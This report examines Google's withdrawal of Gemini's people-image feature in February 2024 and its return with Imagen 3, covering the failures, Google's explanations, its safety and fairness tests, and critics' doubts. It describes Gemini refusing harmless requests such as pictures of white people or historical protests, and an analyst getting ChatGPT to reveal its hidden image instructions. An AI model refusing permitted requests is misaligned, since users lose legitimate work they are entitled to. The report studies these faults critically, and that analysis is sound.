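# Google's return of AI-generated people to Gemini with Imagen 3, August 2024

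## What failed in February 2024 and why the pause lasted six months

On 28 August 2024 Google announced that paying users of Gemini, its AI chatbot, would again be able to generate images of people, a feature it had switched off six months earlier. According to its blog post that day, *New in Gemini*, early access would begin in English for Advanced, Business and Enterprise subscribers, with a new image model, Imagen 3, and limits on real people, minors and graphic scenes.

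Google launched the original feature at the start of February 2024 and withdrew it about three weeks later, on 22 February, after users found two faults. The first was false history, as when Gemini drew people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers and a woman as pope. The second was over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because the system wrongly treats it as sensitive. This was clearest when users asked for pictures of white people. Google had already adjusted the product to avoid an older fault, default skew, which is the tendency of image models to draw mostly one kind of person when the request doesn't specify. Default skew usually favours light-skinned people and men.

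### How a chatbot produces an image

Gemini, the chatbot Google called Bard until February 2024, used a separate text-to-image model, Imagen 2, to generate pictures. When a user asked for a picture, Gemini sent a written prompt to Imagen 2 and displayed the images it returned. That prompt could differ from what the user had typed.

A text-to-image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures, then generates images that best fit the patterns it learned for a given prompt. Such models therefore tend to exaggerate stereotypes, as Robertson explained in The Verge article *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. In 2023 tests that Robertson cites, the prompt "a productive person" produced only white figures, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced only what looked like people of colour. OpenAI's early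 image model DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities.

A company that wants its image generator to show a wider range of people can change the model or the app around it. To change the model, it can filter or rebalance the training pictures, which can number in the billions, or it can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is a further round of training late in development that sometimes uses human ratings. The Washington Post's report on the Gemini pause described adding rules around a finished model as cheaper and less onerous, and said companies typically do this after bad publicity.

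Under such rules, the app can rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it, for example by adding "Asian" or "African" to a request that names no ethnicity. It can generate more pictures than it needs and choose which to show. It can also block a request outright, which does not make the pictures more varied but is the usual protection against violent or sexual images. Diversity tuning means any adjustment, in either place, that makes a system show people of varied ethnicity and gender when the request does not specify them.

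OpenAI adopted the practice before Google, announcing a system-level change of this kind for DALL-E in July 2022. When it later added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT, the journalist Casey Newton noticed the chatbot adding gender and racial terms to his prompts. Newton explained the commercial reason in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. A chatbot often has no information about who is using it or whom that person expects to see, so showing a varied set of people makes it more likely that at least one picture will suit the user on the first attempt.

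### What users and reporters found

The best-known images came from posts on X. In one, Gemini appeared to answer a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" with four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man. The same account posted images of an Indian woman and a Black man as results for "an image of a pope". The Washington Post described both posts and treated some of the complaints as weaker than others. The Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, but several of the cardinals whom observers then saw as possible successors to Pope Francis were Black, and the prompt did not specify a past pope.

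Posts like these are imperfect evidence, since a screenshot may not show everything the user typed. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts produced the widely shared pictures of a Black female founder and of Black and Asian German soldiers. Reporters' own tests are stronger evidence. On 21 February a colleague of Robertson's asked Gemini's mobile app for "a German soldier from 1943" and received what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man. The first female senator, who was white, took her seat in 1922. Robertson considered the senators worse than a mistake about costume or dates because the picture erased a real history of discrimination.

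Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Fox Business reported in *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* that Fox News Digital asked several times for a picture of a white person. Gemini declined each time in similar terms, saying the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race." DIGIT, a technology news site, described a similar refusal for a white couple and reproduced a user's complaint that Gemini would draw a Black king and queen but not a white pair.

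Gemini also over-refused requests that had little to do with whiteness. On 23 February, the Associated Press asked for images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square, and Gemini declined all three. Google had paused images of people by then, which could explain some of the refusals. But in one case the stated reason was to avoid misinformation or the "trivialization of sensitive topics", which suggests a rule about subject matter.

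None of these tests measured how often the faults occurred. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six requests that left race open, including an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, and Gemini produced white people. Robertson's request for "the Founding Fathers", in the plural, produced groups of almost exclusively white men. On desktop, Robertson could not get an image of the 1943 soldier at all. Results varied with the wording and the device, and possibly with the time of the request, since Google had promised on 21 February to start improving its historical images immediately. The tests show that both faults were real and easy to trigger, but they do not support the broader charge that Gemini never drew white people.

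The political reaction was quick. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, attacked Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", the New York Post put one of the images on its front page, and House Republicans took up the story. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.4 percent, and some technology analysts called for the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign.

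### Google's explanation

Google's fullest public account came on 23 February from Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran its search business. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) began with what the company had wanted. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may prefer to see a range of people. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. By this standard, Gemini's refusals to draw white people were product failures rather than policy.

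Raghavan then named two causes. Google had tuned the model to show variety but made no exception for requests where variety was plainly wrong, which led to the false history. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended and treated some entirely bland prompts as sensitive, which led to the over-refusal.

Adding variety to image prompts can help with one request and fail with another. Suppose an app makes four copies of each prompt and adds a different description to each: Black, South Asian, East Asian and white, with a mixture of men and women. (This is an illustration, not a record of Gemini's code.) If the user asks for "a doctor", all four pictures are good answers, because the request left ethnicity and gender open and doctors of every such description exist. Without the additions, the user might have received four white men. If the user asks for "a German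 soldier in 1943", the same step produces a Black man or an Asian woman in German uniform. The user didn't specify race here either, but the year and the army imply that the soldier would almost certainly be a white man.

A rule that checks only whether the user has mentioned race or gender cannot tell these requests apart, because neither prompt mentions them. OpenAI had described its 2022 rule as applying when the user did not specify race or gender. To treat the soldier differently, a system has to work out from the setting who could plausibly have been there, and do the same for senators, popes and any other group a user might request. Turning the additions off altogether would fix the image of the soldier but bring back the four white doctors. Pichai later said in a Bloomberg interview, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai and the Future of Search* (2024), that Google wanted representative results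 for generic requests such as teachers, doctors or nurses, and that its mistake was that "we over applied" the adjustment to cases where it never belonged.

Neither Raghavan nor Pichai described the exact mechanism. "Tuning" could refer to the training of Imagen 2, to instructions in the Gemini app, or to both, and Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team and was by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, gave the Post two possible explanations, both inferred from outside Google. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts without showing the user, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or it might have been generating, say, ten pictures, scoring them by skin tone, and prioritizing those with darker skin for the four it showed the user. Platformer reported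 as fact that Gemini rewrote users' prompts, but the Google statements it quoted do not confirm this.

The published examples fit rewriting better than re-ranking. Choosing among ten pictures can only promote what the image model has already drawn, and a model that follows its training pictures would seldom draw an Asian woman as a German soldier unprompted. Gemini also introduced Robertson's senators as "diverse", a word that was not in the request, which suggests that the chatbot added the idea. That rewriting caused the errors is still an inference. It also explains the refusals poorly, since adding a word to a prompt would produce a wrong picture, not a refusal. Platformer nevertheless traced the refusals to rewriting, whereas Raghavan gave them a separate cause. The difference matters because Google could fix the historical errors without fixing the excessive caution. Critics later disputed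 whether the root problem was in the app's rules or in the training data.

### From the pause to the return

Google first responded on Wednesday 21 February, saying that Gemini's wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here." The pause followed on Thursday morning. Gemini did not generate any images when Popular Science tested it for *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*. It displayed a message that Google was working to improve its images of people. On Friday, Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before any return.

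Google's leaders at first expected to fix the problem quickly. On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the company hoped to have the feature back "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks", NBC Boston reported. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) quotes him calling the push for variety a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly". His description suggests that Google needed to make an existing adjustment more selective.

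Pichai wrote to staff the following evening about offensive text answers as well as images. Semafor printed the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024). Pichai reported "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) described this as a pledge to relaunch within weeks, but Pichai gave no date in the memo, writing that Google would keep at it "for however long it takes."

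Others blamed haste. In a video that Fortune (2024) reported in early March, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up" and blamed "mostly" a lack of thorough testing. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, had told Platformer in February that the problem was solvable but would take "a lot of work", and that the people responsible at Google had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time they had. He argued that a system must show the past accurately and also avoid drawing every present-day chief executive as a white man. More testing would expose failures of either kind, but would not by itself produce a system that got both right.

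By May the plan had changed. Bloomberg's *Google’s Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024), published on 8 May, reported that images of people were still off and that Pichai had ordered a complete rebuild. Pichai said Google was already training its next generation of image models and saw "an opportunity to do everything from the ground up correct". He again expected a short wait, "a few weeks from now". The rebuild is the best available explanation for the length of the pause, because training, testing and releasing a new image model takes longer than changing a rule in an app. The delay was partly a choice, since Google could have tried to repair the feature on Imagen 2 instead of replacing the model.

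Google announced Imagen 3 on 14 May at I/O, its annual developer conference, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Veo Video Generator and Imagen 3 Try to Keep Up* (2024). Android Authority's *Everyone can now try Google's most advanced image generator* (2024) reported that some owners of Google's Pixel phones already had the model by the time it came to Gemini in late August. Over the days after 28 August, Google gave Imagen 3 to all Gemini users, in every language the app supported, but it limited images of people, the feature that had failed, to an early-access version for paying subscribers working in English. This partial return came just over six months after Hassabis had spoken of a pause of a couple of weeks.

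## Google's case for bringing the feature back: the limits and the tests

Dave Citron, a senior director of product management at Google, made the public case for the return in the blog post of 28 August. He wrote that Google had made "significant progress" with images of people and credited four kinds of work: technical improvements to the product, better evaluation sets (collections of prompts for checking a system's output), red teaming, and clear product principles. The list closely matches what Pichai had promised staff in February. Citron gave no figures and did not say what the technical improvements were. None of the five sample prompts in the post was for an image of a person. They produced images of a baby dragon, a ball gown made of napkins, a mountain range, an abstract painting and a rose petal.

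Google published more detailed evidence about Imagen 3 itself. Its tests show the new model skewed less by default than Imagen 2, but they provide much less evidence about historically inaccurate images and almost none about over-refusal.

### Who could use the feature, and what it would not draw

The feature reached subscribers gradually. CBS News reported in *Google relaunches Gemini AI tool that lets users create images of people* that some Gemini Advanced users still did not have it the day after the announcement, and that their requests returned a message that the feature was "coming soon". Google also barred users under 18 from making images of any kind, according to its help page *Generate images with Gemini Apps*, which dates from the period when only subscribers could generate images of people.

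Citron listed three exclusions: photorealistic, identifiable individuals; minors; and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. An identifiable individual is a real person whom a viewer could recognise. Some reporters read the comma after "photorealistic" as separating two exclusions. Bloomberg reported in *Google to let some users generate images of people after scandal* (2024), published by The Star, that users could not create any photorealistic imagery. Android Central's *Gemini image generation gets a major upgrade* likewise described a ban on photorealistic photos of people. NBC Los Angeles dropped the comma and reported a single category, "photorealistic identifiable individuals".

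NBC's reading was correct. Citron's own samples included a photorealistic mountain, and Google's help page suggested "photorealistic" as a style to ask for. The clearest evidence is Android Authority's hands-on review, *I tested Google’s fancy image generator and quickly found its limits* (2024). In November, the reviewer used a Gemini Advanced account to generate pictures of invented people, and some were so realistic that it was hard to tell whether they were AI-generated. The account would not generate pictures of famous people.

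PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator Is Coming to Gemini* (2024) described the rule as covering public figures. That description is slightly too narrow, since private citizens can be identifiable too, but public figures are more likely to be a problem. An image model can match a name to a face only if the two appear together many times in its training data, which is far more common for a president than for a private citizen.

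Google said its rule on prominent people included "certain queries that could lead to outputs of prominent people", as quoted in Dexerto's *Google brings back controversial AI image generation tool after backlash*. Google's help page from the time has no such wording, and neither does a 2026 version, *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*. Both instead refer users to the company's general terms and its policy on prohibited uses.

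Because the rule applies to "queries" rather than finished pictures, it can refuse a request before any picture exists, so it will also stop some requests that would not have produced a recognisable face. A request for "a pope" or "a Founding Father" could plausibly trigger it, because everyone in those groups was a real and prominent person. If so, Gemini would avoid some of February's errors by declining the request, without having become any better at depicting history. Google did not say which queries the rule covered, so this is only a possibility.

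The limit on real people predated the February failure. Raghavan wrote at the time that Google had tuned the original feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He did not mention minors, but he was giving examples, not a complete list. Such limits guard against abuses such as faked photographs of politicians and sexual images of children. They do not directly address what went wrong in February, which involved requests for invented people, such as a German soldier or a white couple, rather than identifiable individuals.

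Google had already used SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-generated images, with Imagen 2, and kept it for Imagen 3. It later added a visible mark, according to Google's *Reimagine your photos with a prompt*. A watermark can help someone establish where a picture came from, but it doesn't correct a false picture of a nineteenth-century senator.

Citron also warned that not every image would be perfect. Raghavan had said in February that he could not promise Gemini would never produce embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* also acknowledged that Gemini might overgeneralize, especially when given challenging prompts. Google promised fewer failures than before but never said how many it would accept.

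### How Google built and checked Imagen 3

Google published a technical paper on Imagen 3 in August 2024 and revised it after releasing an updated model that December. The revision added results on the new model's image quality and how well its images matched their prompts, but no fairness results for that model. The paper's fairness figures therefore most likely describe the version of Imagen 3 that Gemini received in August.

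Google wanted Imagen 3 to follow the user's request as closely as possible and to avoid producing content that broke company policy on child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, or violence and gore. In principle, it also treated over-refusal as a failure, noting that a model that refused every request would comply with every policy but be no use to anyone.

Google's safeguards began with the training data, from which it removed unsafe, violent and low-quality pictures. It also removed AI-generated pictures, because a new model can learn an older model's flaws and biases from them. It deleted duplicates and gave less weight to pictures that closely resembled each other, which makes a model less likely to reproduce particular training images.

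Google then used Gemini models to add synthetic captions to each picture's original one. A caption from the web might be only "our team at the conference", whereas a synthetic one can describe the people, their clothes and the room. Training on fuller descriptions helps a model learn small details. Google also filtered out captions that were unsafe or contained personal information. Removing personal information probably weakens the link between names and faces, though Google did not present the filtering as a way to enforce the rule on identifiable individuals. It also reviewed how the data represented different groups of people, but did not publish its findings or say whether it rebalanced the pictures as a result.

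Once it had trained the model, Google added filters to block harmful outputs and applied the SynthID watermark. It evaluated Imagen 3 in four ways:

- **Development evaluations** gave the team building the model quick, automated feedback. One program examined the prompt and the picture together, because two harmless things can be offensive in combination. The words "image of a pig" are innocuous until they accompany a picture of someone from a marginalised group.
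- **Assurance evaluations** informed the decision to release the model. A separate team ran them, using test data that the developers had not trained on.
- **Red teaming** involved both Google specialists and recruited participants. They tried to make the model break policy, and they also looked for harmful stereotypes and historical inaccuracies.
- **External evaluations** came from paid outside groups, including academics, civil society organisations and companies. They chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently.

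Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the results of this process before deciding whether to release a model.

The process Google described was thorough, and the red teamers explicitly looked for historical errors, the most notorious fault in February. But Google reported most of the results in words, without violation rates. It said Imagen 3 broke safety policies about as often as Imagen 2 or less often in the development tests, and less often overall in the assurance tests. Google did not publish what the red teamers or the outside groups found, so readers cannot tell how many historical errors the testers found or whether Google fixed them.

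### The fairness tests

Google published figures on default skew from two tests. In the assurance test, the team generated 100 images for each of 140 professions, or 14,000 images per model. It then sorted the people in them by perceived age, gender and skin tone. For skin tone, it used the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

The development test used generic requests for people, and automated classifiers sorted the resulting images into categories. Google also counted how many prompts were "homogeneous", meaning that all their images fell into the same category.

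| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **140 professions** | | |
| Skin tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Skin tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Perceived women | 30% | 36% |
| Perceived women who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| Perceived men who looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |
| **Generic requests for people** | | |
| Skin tones 1–3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
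| Skin tones 4–6 | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Skin tones 9–10 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Perceived women | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| People who looked 30 or younger | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| Prompts with only one perceived gender | 50.00% | 15.48% |
| Prompts with only one skin-tone group | 25.89% | 19.66% |
| Prompts with only one age group | 36.16% | 25.94% |

Imagen 3 drew more women and more dark-skinned people than Imagen 2 in both tests, but the skew remained large. Nearly six in ten of its professionals had skin tones 1 to 3, and nearly two-thirds looked male. The darkest tones appeared in only 0.3% of the 14,000 images, or about 42. The women also looked younger than the men. Google concluded that Imagen 3 still tended towards lighter skin, male faces and younger women, though less than Imagen 2 had.

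The improvement was also uneven. On generic requests, about two-fifths of the gain for skin tones 7 to 10 came from a drop in the share of the middle group, tones 4 to 6. The age distribution in the same test became slightly less even.

The biggest change was in how often a prompt produced people of only one perceived gender, which fell from half of prompts with Imagen 2 to fewer than one in six with Imagen 3. The drop for skin tone was much smaller. Measuring each prompt separately can show bias that is hidden in overall totals. If a model draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman, and testers ask for doctors and nurses equally often, the total will be half men and half women even though every prompt produces only one gender.

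These percentages are more useful for comparing the two models than on their own. Google did not say how many images it generated for each generic prompt, and two images are much more likely to match than ten. It also did not say what mix of people it was aiming for, so the tests show the direction of the change but not how far the new model remained from Google's goal.

### Historical prompts and refusals

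The homogeneity measure does not account for requests where variety would be wrong. It counts four white men the same way whether the request was for "a doctor" or "a German soldier in 1943".

The fairness figures therefore cannot show whether Google had fixed February's mistake. A system that added variety to every prompt, including the soldier and the pope, would do very well on the 140 professions, and so would one that could tell when variety was plausible. To distinguish them, a tester has to include prompts with a narrow range of correct answers and count how often the model gets them right.

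Google ran a qualitative check close to this alongside the professions test. Testers looked for pictures that did not match a demographic term in the prompt. The term could be explicit, as in Raghavan's "white veterinarian", or implied by a group whose membership was defined by history or culture, which would cover the German soldiers. This is the most relevant evidence Google offered on false history, but Google reported only that the model had behaved as users would expect. It did not give the prompts, the number of images or the error rate, or explain how testers decided what users would expect. The check shows that Google knew what to look for, but it is weak evidence that the problem was gone, because an outsider cannot repeat it or judge how hard the prompts were.

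Google offered even less on over-refusal, and it published no refusal rate for harmless requests. Tests of Imagen 3 alone could not have shown how often Gemini refused such requests, because Gemini could refuse one without sending a prompt to the image model. It could refuse a request for a picture of a white couple, for example, even if Imagen 3 would have generated one.

### Testing a model and testing an app

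The rest of Google's published evidence has the same gap, because it comes from tests of Imagen 3 alone, while subscribers used the model through the Gemini app, which has its own rules. Google said that it expected further testing as it built the model into products, and that it ran separate safety reviews for particular applications. It may well have tested the Gemini app thoroughly before 28 August, as Citron's reference to evaluation sets and red teaming suggests, but it published no results from that work.

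The safeguards around one model can also differ between products. According to Google Cloud's developer guide, *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Google blocks an output when its score for certain safety attributes passes a threshold, and customers can request permission to change that threshold. A result from one product may therefore not hold for another, even when both use Imagen 3.

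The figures for Imagen 2 suggest that this gap mattered in February. On its own, Imagen 2 drew professionals with skin tones 1 to 3 in 71% of images and male-looking professionals in 70%. This supports the inference that the excess variety came from tuning around the model, probably from Gemini rewriting prompts. The support is limited because Google tested professions, not historical scenes, and the Imagen 2 it tested may have differed from the version in Gemini.

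If the inference is right, replacing Imagen 2 with Imagen 3 could not alone have fixed the historical inaccuracies. A model that follows instructions more closely might even make such errors more consistent, because it would more reliably draw an Asian woman in a 1943 German uniform when the app's prompt specified one. Google would have needed to change the app so that it left some requests unaltered. Citron's "technical improvements to the product" may have included that change, but Google published nothing that would let an outsider check.

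## Why critics doubted that the problem was solved

Most of Gemini's named critics wrote or spoke between February and April 2024, months before Google put Imagen 3 into the app, so their comments are predictions about the August return. They disagreed about what caused the February failure. Some blamed Google's values, others its haste, and others the pictures and rules that image generators depend on. Each explanation had different implications for whether a new model would help.

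### The company's values

Conservative critics argued that Gemini's pictures reflected what people at Google believed, so a new model built by the same people would have the same fault. Their best evidence came from Gemini's text answers. In the New York Times column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, Douthat (2024) accepted that a crude diversity setting might explain the pictures. But users had also reported that Gemini would argue for being child-free and not for having a large family, and that it refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras. A rule that adds ethnic terms to image prompts can't produce these answers, and Douthat suspected that the same worldview had shaped both the pictures and the text.

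Some former employees traced that worldview to the company's culture. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, quoted an unnamed former Google AI researcher as saying that a model is "just a reflection of the people who trained it." They also interviewed Shaun Maguire, a former partner at Google Ventures, the company's investment arm. He said that with a broken culture, "you’re just going to keep creating broken products," a line that HotAir's *Former Google Insiders* (2024) highlighted. Maguire had left in 2019 and worked in investment, so he was a poor witness to how Google built Gemini. Google Ventures called his claims about its hiring baseless.

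Deedy Das, a former Google software engineer, told NPR in March that he had asked Gemini for an Australian person and received three Asian people and a Black person. Allyn reported in *Google races to find a solution* that Das remembered product managers with a "narrow view of diversity" that covered only race and sexuality. Das, who had left Google before Gemini, also suggested that the company wanted to avoid another scandal like the one in 2015, when its photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. But if Google added variety because it feared embarrassment, it had an equally good reason to restrain the practice after February.

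The most detailed inside account was Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article in the newsletter Pirate Wires based on interviews with unnamed staff. According to Solana, Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model that only rewrote requests. Google had trained that model on examples that a third model generated from several pages of diversity instructions. A request for an auto mechanic became several requests, including ones for an Asian mechanic, a Black female mechanic and a Native American mechanic. The image model then checked the prompts against safety policy, generated the pictures and checked those too. One person close to the work said it took "probably half of our engineering hours."

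If this account is accurate, it supports the critics' view that a new image model alone would not have fixed the historical inaccuracies. But it also weakens the argument about Google's culture, because Google could change those instructions, or exempt historical requests from them, without changing anyone's beliefs.

Solana had another reason to expect more failures. His sources said the Gemini team believed its real mistake was drawing Black and Asian Nazis, which might offend people of colour, rather than leaving white people out of other pictures. A team with that view might fix the pictures of German soldiers and neglect those of white couples. In February, however, Raghavan had written publicly that Google did not want Gemini to refuse images of any group. Block and Reingold quote Sergey Brin as saying of Gemini's text answers that Google had not "fully understood why it leans left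 in many cases", though he added that this was not the intention.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued that Google should remove employees who used its products to pursue a political programme, and the managers who had let them, up to and including Pichai. Pichai was still chief executive in August, so by Thompson's standard the main problem remained when the feature returned. In *The tech overlords want to reshape reality*, an article for the British magazine Spiked, Franklin (2024) predicted that the next Gemini would have the same biases, "displayed more subtly". That prediction is hard to test with the February prompts, because an accurate picture of a German soldier would not refute it. A tester would have to look for small, consistent differences across many requests.

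Margaret Mitchell rejected this diagnosis. Writing in Time, she argued that Google had misapplied the lessons of AI ethics. In her view, developers should work out in advance how people will use a system, including for pictures of the past, but Google had treated every request alike. Mitchell thought an app could judge whether a user wanted a historical picture or a varied one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. She had a stake in the argument, since Google had fired her from the ethics team she founded. Still, her account explains why a company wanting to please a worldwide audience would release pictures that offended so much of it, which the charge of ideology does not.

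The problem also extended beyond Google. Baum and Villasenor (2024) noted in *Rendering misrepresentation*, a Brookings Institution article, that Meta's image generator drew racially diverse Founding Fathers too. That makes Google's internal culture less likely to be the sole cause, although critics such as Franklin blamed Silicon Valley as a whole.

### Haste and poor testing

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argued that Google had rushed the product and tested it badly. The failures support this, because they came from ordinary requests that a tester could easily have tried. The statistician Nate Silver, in a post that Stratechery reproduced, pointed out that asking for groups such as Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case".

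Yash Sheth, another former engineer whom Allyn interviewed, said that Google tests its products at length before release, but complained that the testers were Google's own staff, "in the same bubble" as the people who built the product. As an example of what they could miss, Allyn noted that Gemini blocked requests for Nazis but accepted a request for a 1940s German soldier. More weeks of testing by the same people might not have exposed that gap.

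In August, a Google spokesperson addressed this complaint in a statement to TechCrunch, reported by SFist (2024). The spokesperson said the company had "significantly reduced the potential for undesirable responses" through internal and external red teaming and work with independent experts, and had concentrated on "rigorously testing people generation before turning it back on." The six-month pause makes the claim of greater care believable, but Google did not name the experts in that statement or say what they had found.

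Solana's sources said people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the February launch. If that is true, haste may not fully explain the failure, because somebody had found the problem in time and Google released the feature anyway. Better testing helps only if the people who find a fault can delay a launch. Mitchell suspected that they could not, and guessed that Google had given its specialists in how people use technology less power than its engineers. The long pause suggests that Google had become more cautious by August, at least about this feature.

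### Training data and the limits of a patch

Other experts doubted that Google could repair the feature just by correcting its rules. The researcher Sourojit Ghosh argued that a patch could restore historical context but would not remove the stereotypes a model had learned from its training images. TechRound reported that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at Surrey University, expected the problem to be "quite deeply embedded" in the data and in the algorithms above it.

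TechRound also quoted Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, who called it "a bit presumptuous" of Google to promise a fix within weeks. The fix took longer than that. Her reason went beyond training data: "there's no single answer to what the outputs should be". If a user asks for twenty doctors, the pictures could match the doctors in the user's country, match doctors worldwide, or show every group equally. Google could use better data to learn what each of those mixtures looks like, but it would still have to decide which one to show.

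OpenAI had chosen something close to equal shares. According to Semafor, the analyst Dylan Patel got ChatGPT to reveal its hidden instructions for images, which told it to "use all different descents with equal probability." Baum and Villasenor proposed a different standard for places. Under theirs, street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should each show the people typically found there. The two standards conflict, because an app that chose equally among six descents would show about two East Asians in a group of twelve people on a Tokyo street.

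Baum and Villasenor also found that a diversity rule can work unevenly within one product. In March and April 2024 they tested DALL-E 3, which expands a short request into a detailed prompt that they could read. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the expanded prompt began with "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety. When they asked for just "rich people", the expanded prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it.

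Their third request, "a successful person", produced 20 pictures of people who all appeared to be young white men. None of the 20 expanded prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model had supplied those features itself. This is good evidence for Ghosh's view. The added instruction covered up the model's default where certain words triggered it, and the default returned everywhere else. The tests were small and did not include Gemini. (Google and Meta both donate to Brookings, which says its donors do not influence its findings.)

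Collecting better pictures is not simple either. An essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities called image models "brittle" and recalled that Google, in an earlier effort to improve its facial recognition data, controversially gave gift cards to homeless people with dark skin.

Google could answer part of this criticism. In its own tests, Imagen 3 showed less default skew than Imagen 2. Google also offered a practical answer to Luccioni in its August post, saying that users "remain in control of the creative process" and could ask for changes if the first picture was not what they wanted. This lets each user decide what the right mixture is, but it helps less if they don't notice the default, and not at all if Gemini refuses their request.

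### The reception in August

News outlets mostly reported the return by quoting Citron's post, but they described the original fault differently. CBS News said Google had suspended the tool over concerns that it "could not reliably depict White people", and PetaPixel recalled the accusation that Gemini was "erasing" them. NBC Los Angeles wrote of inaccuracies in historical pictures. Landi (2024), in *Google updates AI image generation tools following inaccuracy incident*, reported that some critics had accused Google of anti-white bias, while others thought it had overcorrected for older systems that mislabelled Black faces. Axios' headline, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024), mentioned no fault.

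Some reports credited Google with more than it had claimed. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reported that Google said Imagen 3 had guardrails against overcorrecting for diversity, but Citron's post mentioned only "built-in safeguards" and did not refer to the February errors. Tom's Hardware's *Google renames its AI image generation tool to Imagen 3* expressed hope for more accurate results, partly because of "better data sets", but Google had announced better *evaluation* sets, not better training data.

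Futurism asked whether Google had "really done its homework" and said it remained to be seen whether Imagen 3 would produce racially diverse Nazis, but it reported no tests of its own. PetaPixel did try Imagen 3 and judged it a rival to Midjourney and DALL-E, but only on picture quality. None of these reports quoted an independent expert on whether Google had fixed the February faults, and few named experts seem to have commented on the return that month.

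The Decoder's *Google adds custom chatbots and improved image generation to Gemini* argued that Google's limits might achieve little, because one large company with loose rules could be enough to destroy public trust in images. Elon Musk's X was by then offering an image model called Flux through its chatbot Grok, with few restrictions even on political pictures. Engadget also compared Google with Grok, but in Google's favour, contrasting Google's ban on identifiable people with Grok's "problematic deepfakes".

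Both points are reasonable, but neither has much bearing on whether Google had repaired Gemini, since the February faults did not involve deepfakes.

### What remained in dispute

Google and its critics disagreed least about historical prompts. Google said it had made progress with images of people, and even Ghosh accepted that a patch could restore historical context. Critics doubted whether a fix would extend beyond the notorious examples. Baum and Villasenor quote Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, describing companies as "playing whack-a-mole" with whatever attracts the most attention. A fair test would therefore need to include less famous subjects as well as popes and German soldiers.

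Refusals of harmless requests should be counted separately. Testing the charge of anti-white bias also requires pairs of requests that differ only in race, such as one for a white couple and one for a Black couple. The critics have a much stronger case if Gemini repeatedly refuses only the request for the white couple. If it refuses both, the fault is general caution.

The disagreement over default skew is partly about facts and partly about aims. Tests can show whom Gemini draws when a user asks for a doctor, but not whether Google should adjust that result. Mitchell favoured adjusting it, while Franklin thought doing so could lead to distorting reality.

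Google and its critics also disagreed about how much outsiders should take on trust. Google asked the public to rely on its unpublished tests of the app. Subscribers could try their own prompts, but a single good or bad picture proves little, and Google could change the app's instructions between tests. An outside check would need to repeat the same prompts many times on known dates and record every refusal.

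## What the evidence since the return shows

Google replaced Imagen 3 within a year of restoring images of people, so much of the later evidence concerns its successors. Researchers have measured how diversity instructions affect historical accuracy, though in other companies' models. An audit of 1,600 pictures found a very large default skew in one of Google's newer models, which the auditor tested outside the Gemini app. Reports of harmless requests being refused come from frustrated users, who did not count how often such requests succeeded.

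### From Imagen 3 to Nano Banana

In October 2024, free Gemini users could generate images with Imagen 3, but not images of people. Google had lifted that restriction by February 2025. In August 2025 it introduced Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a model nicknamed Nano Banana, which let users edit their own photographs.

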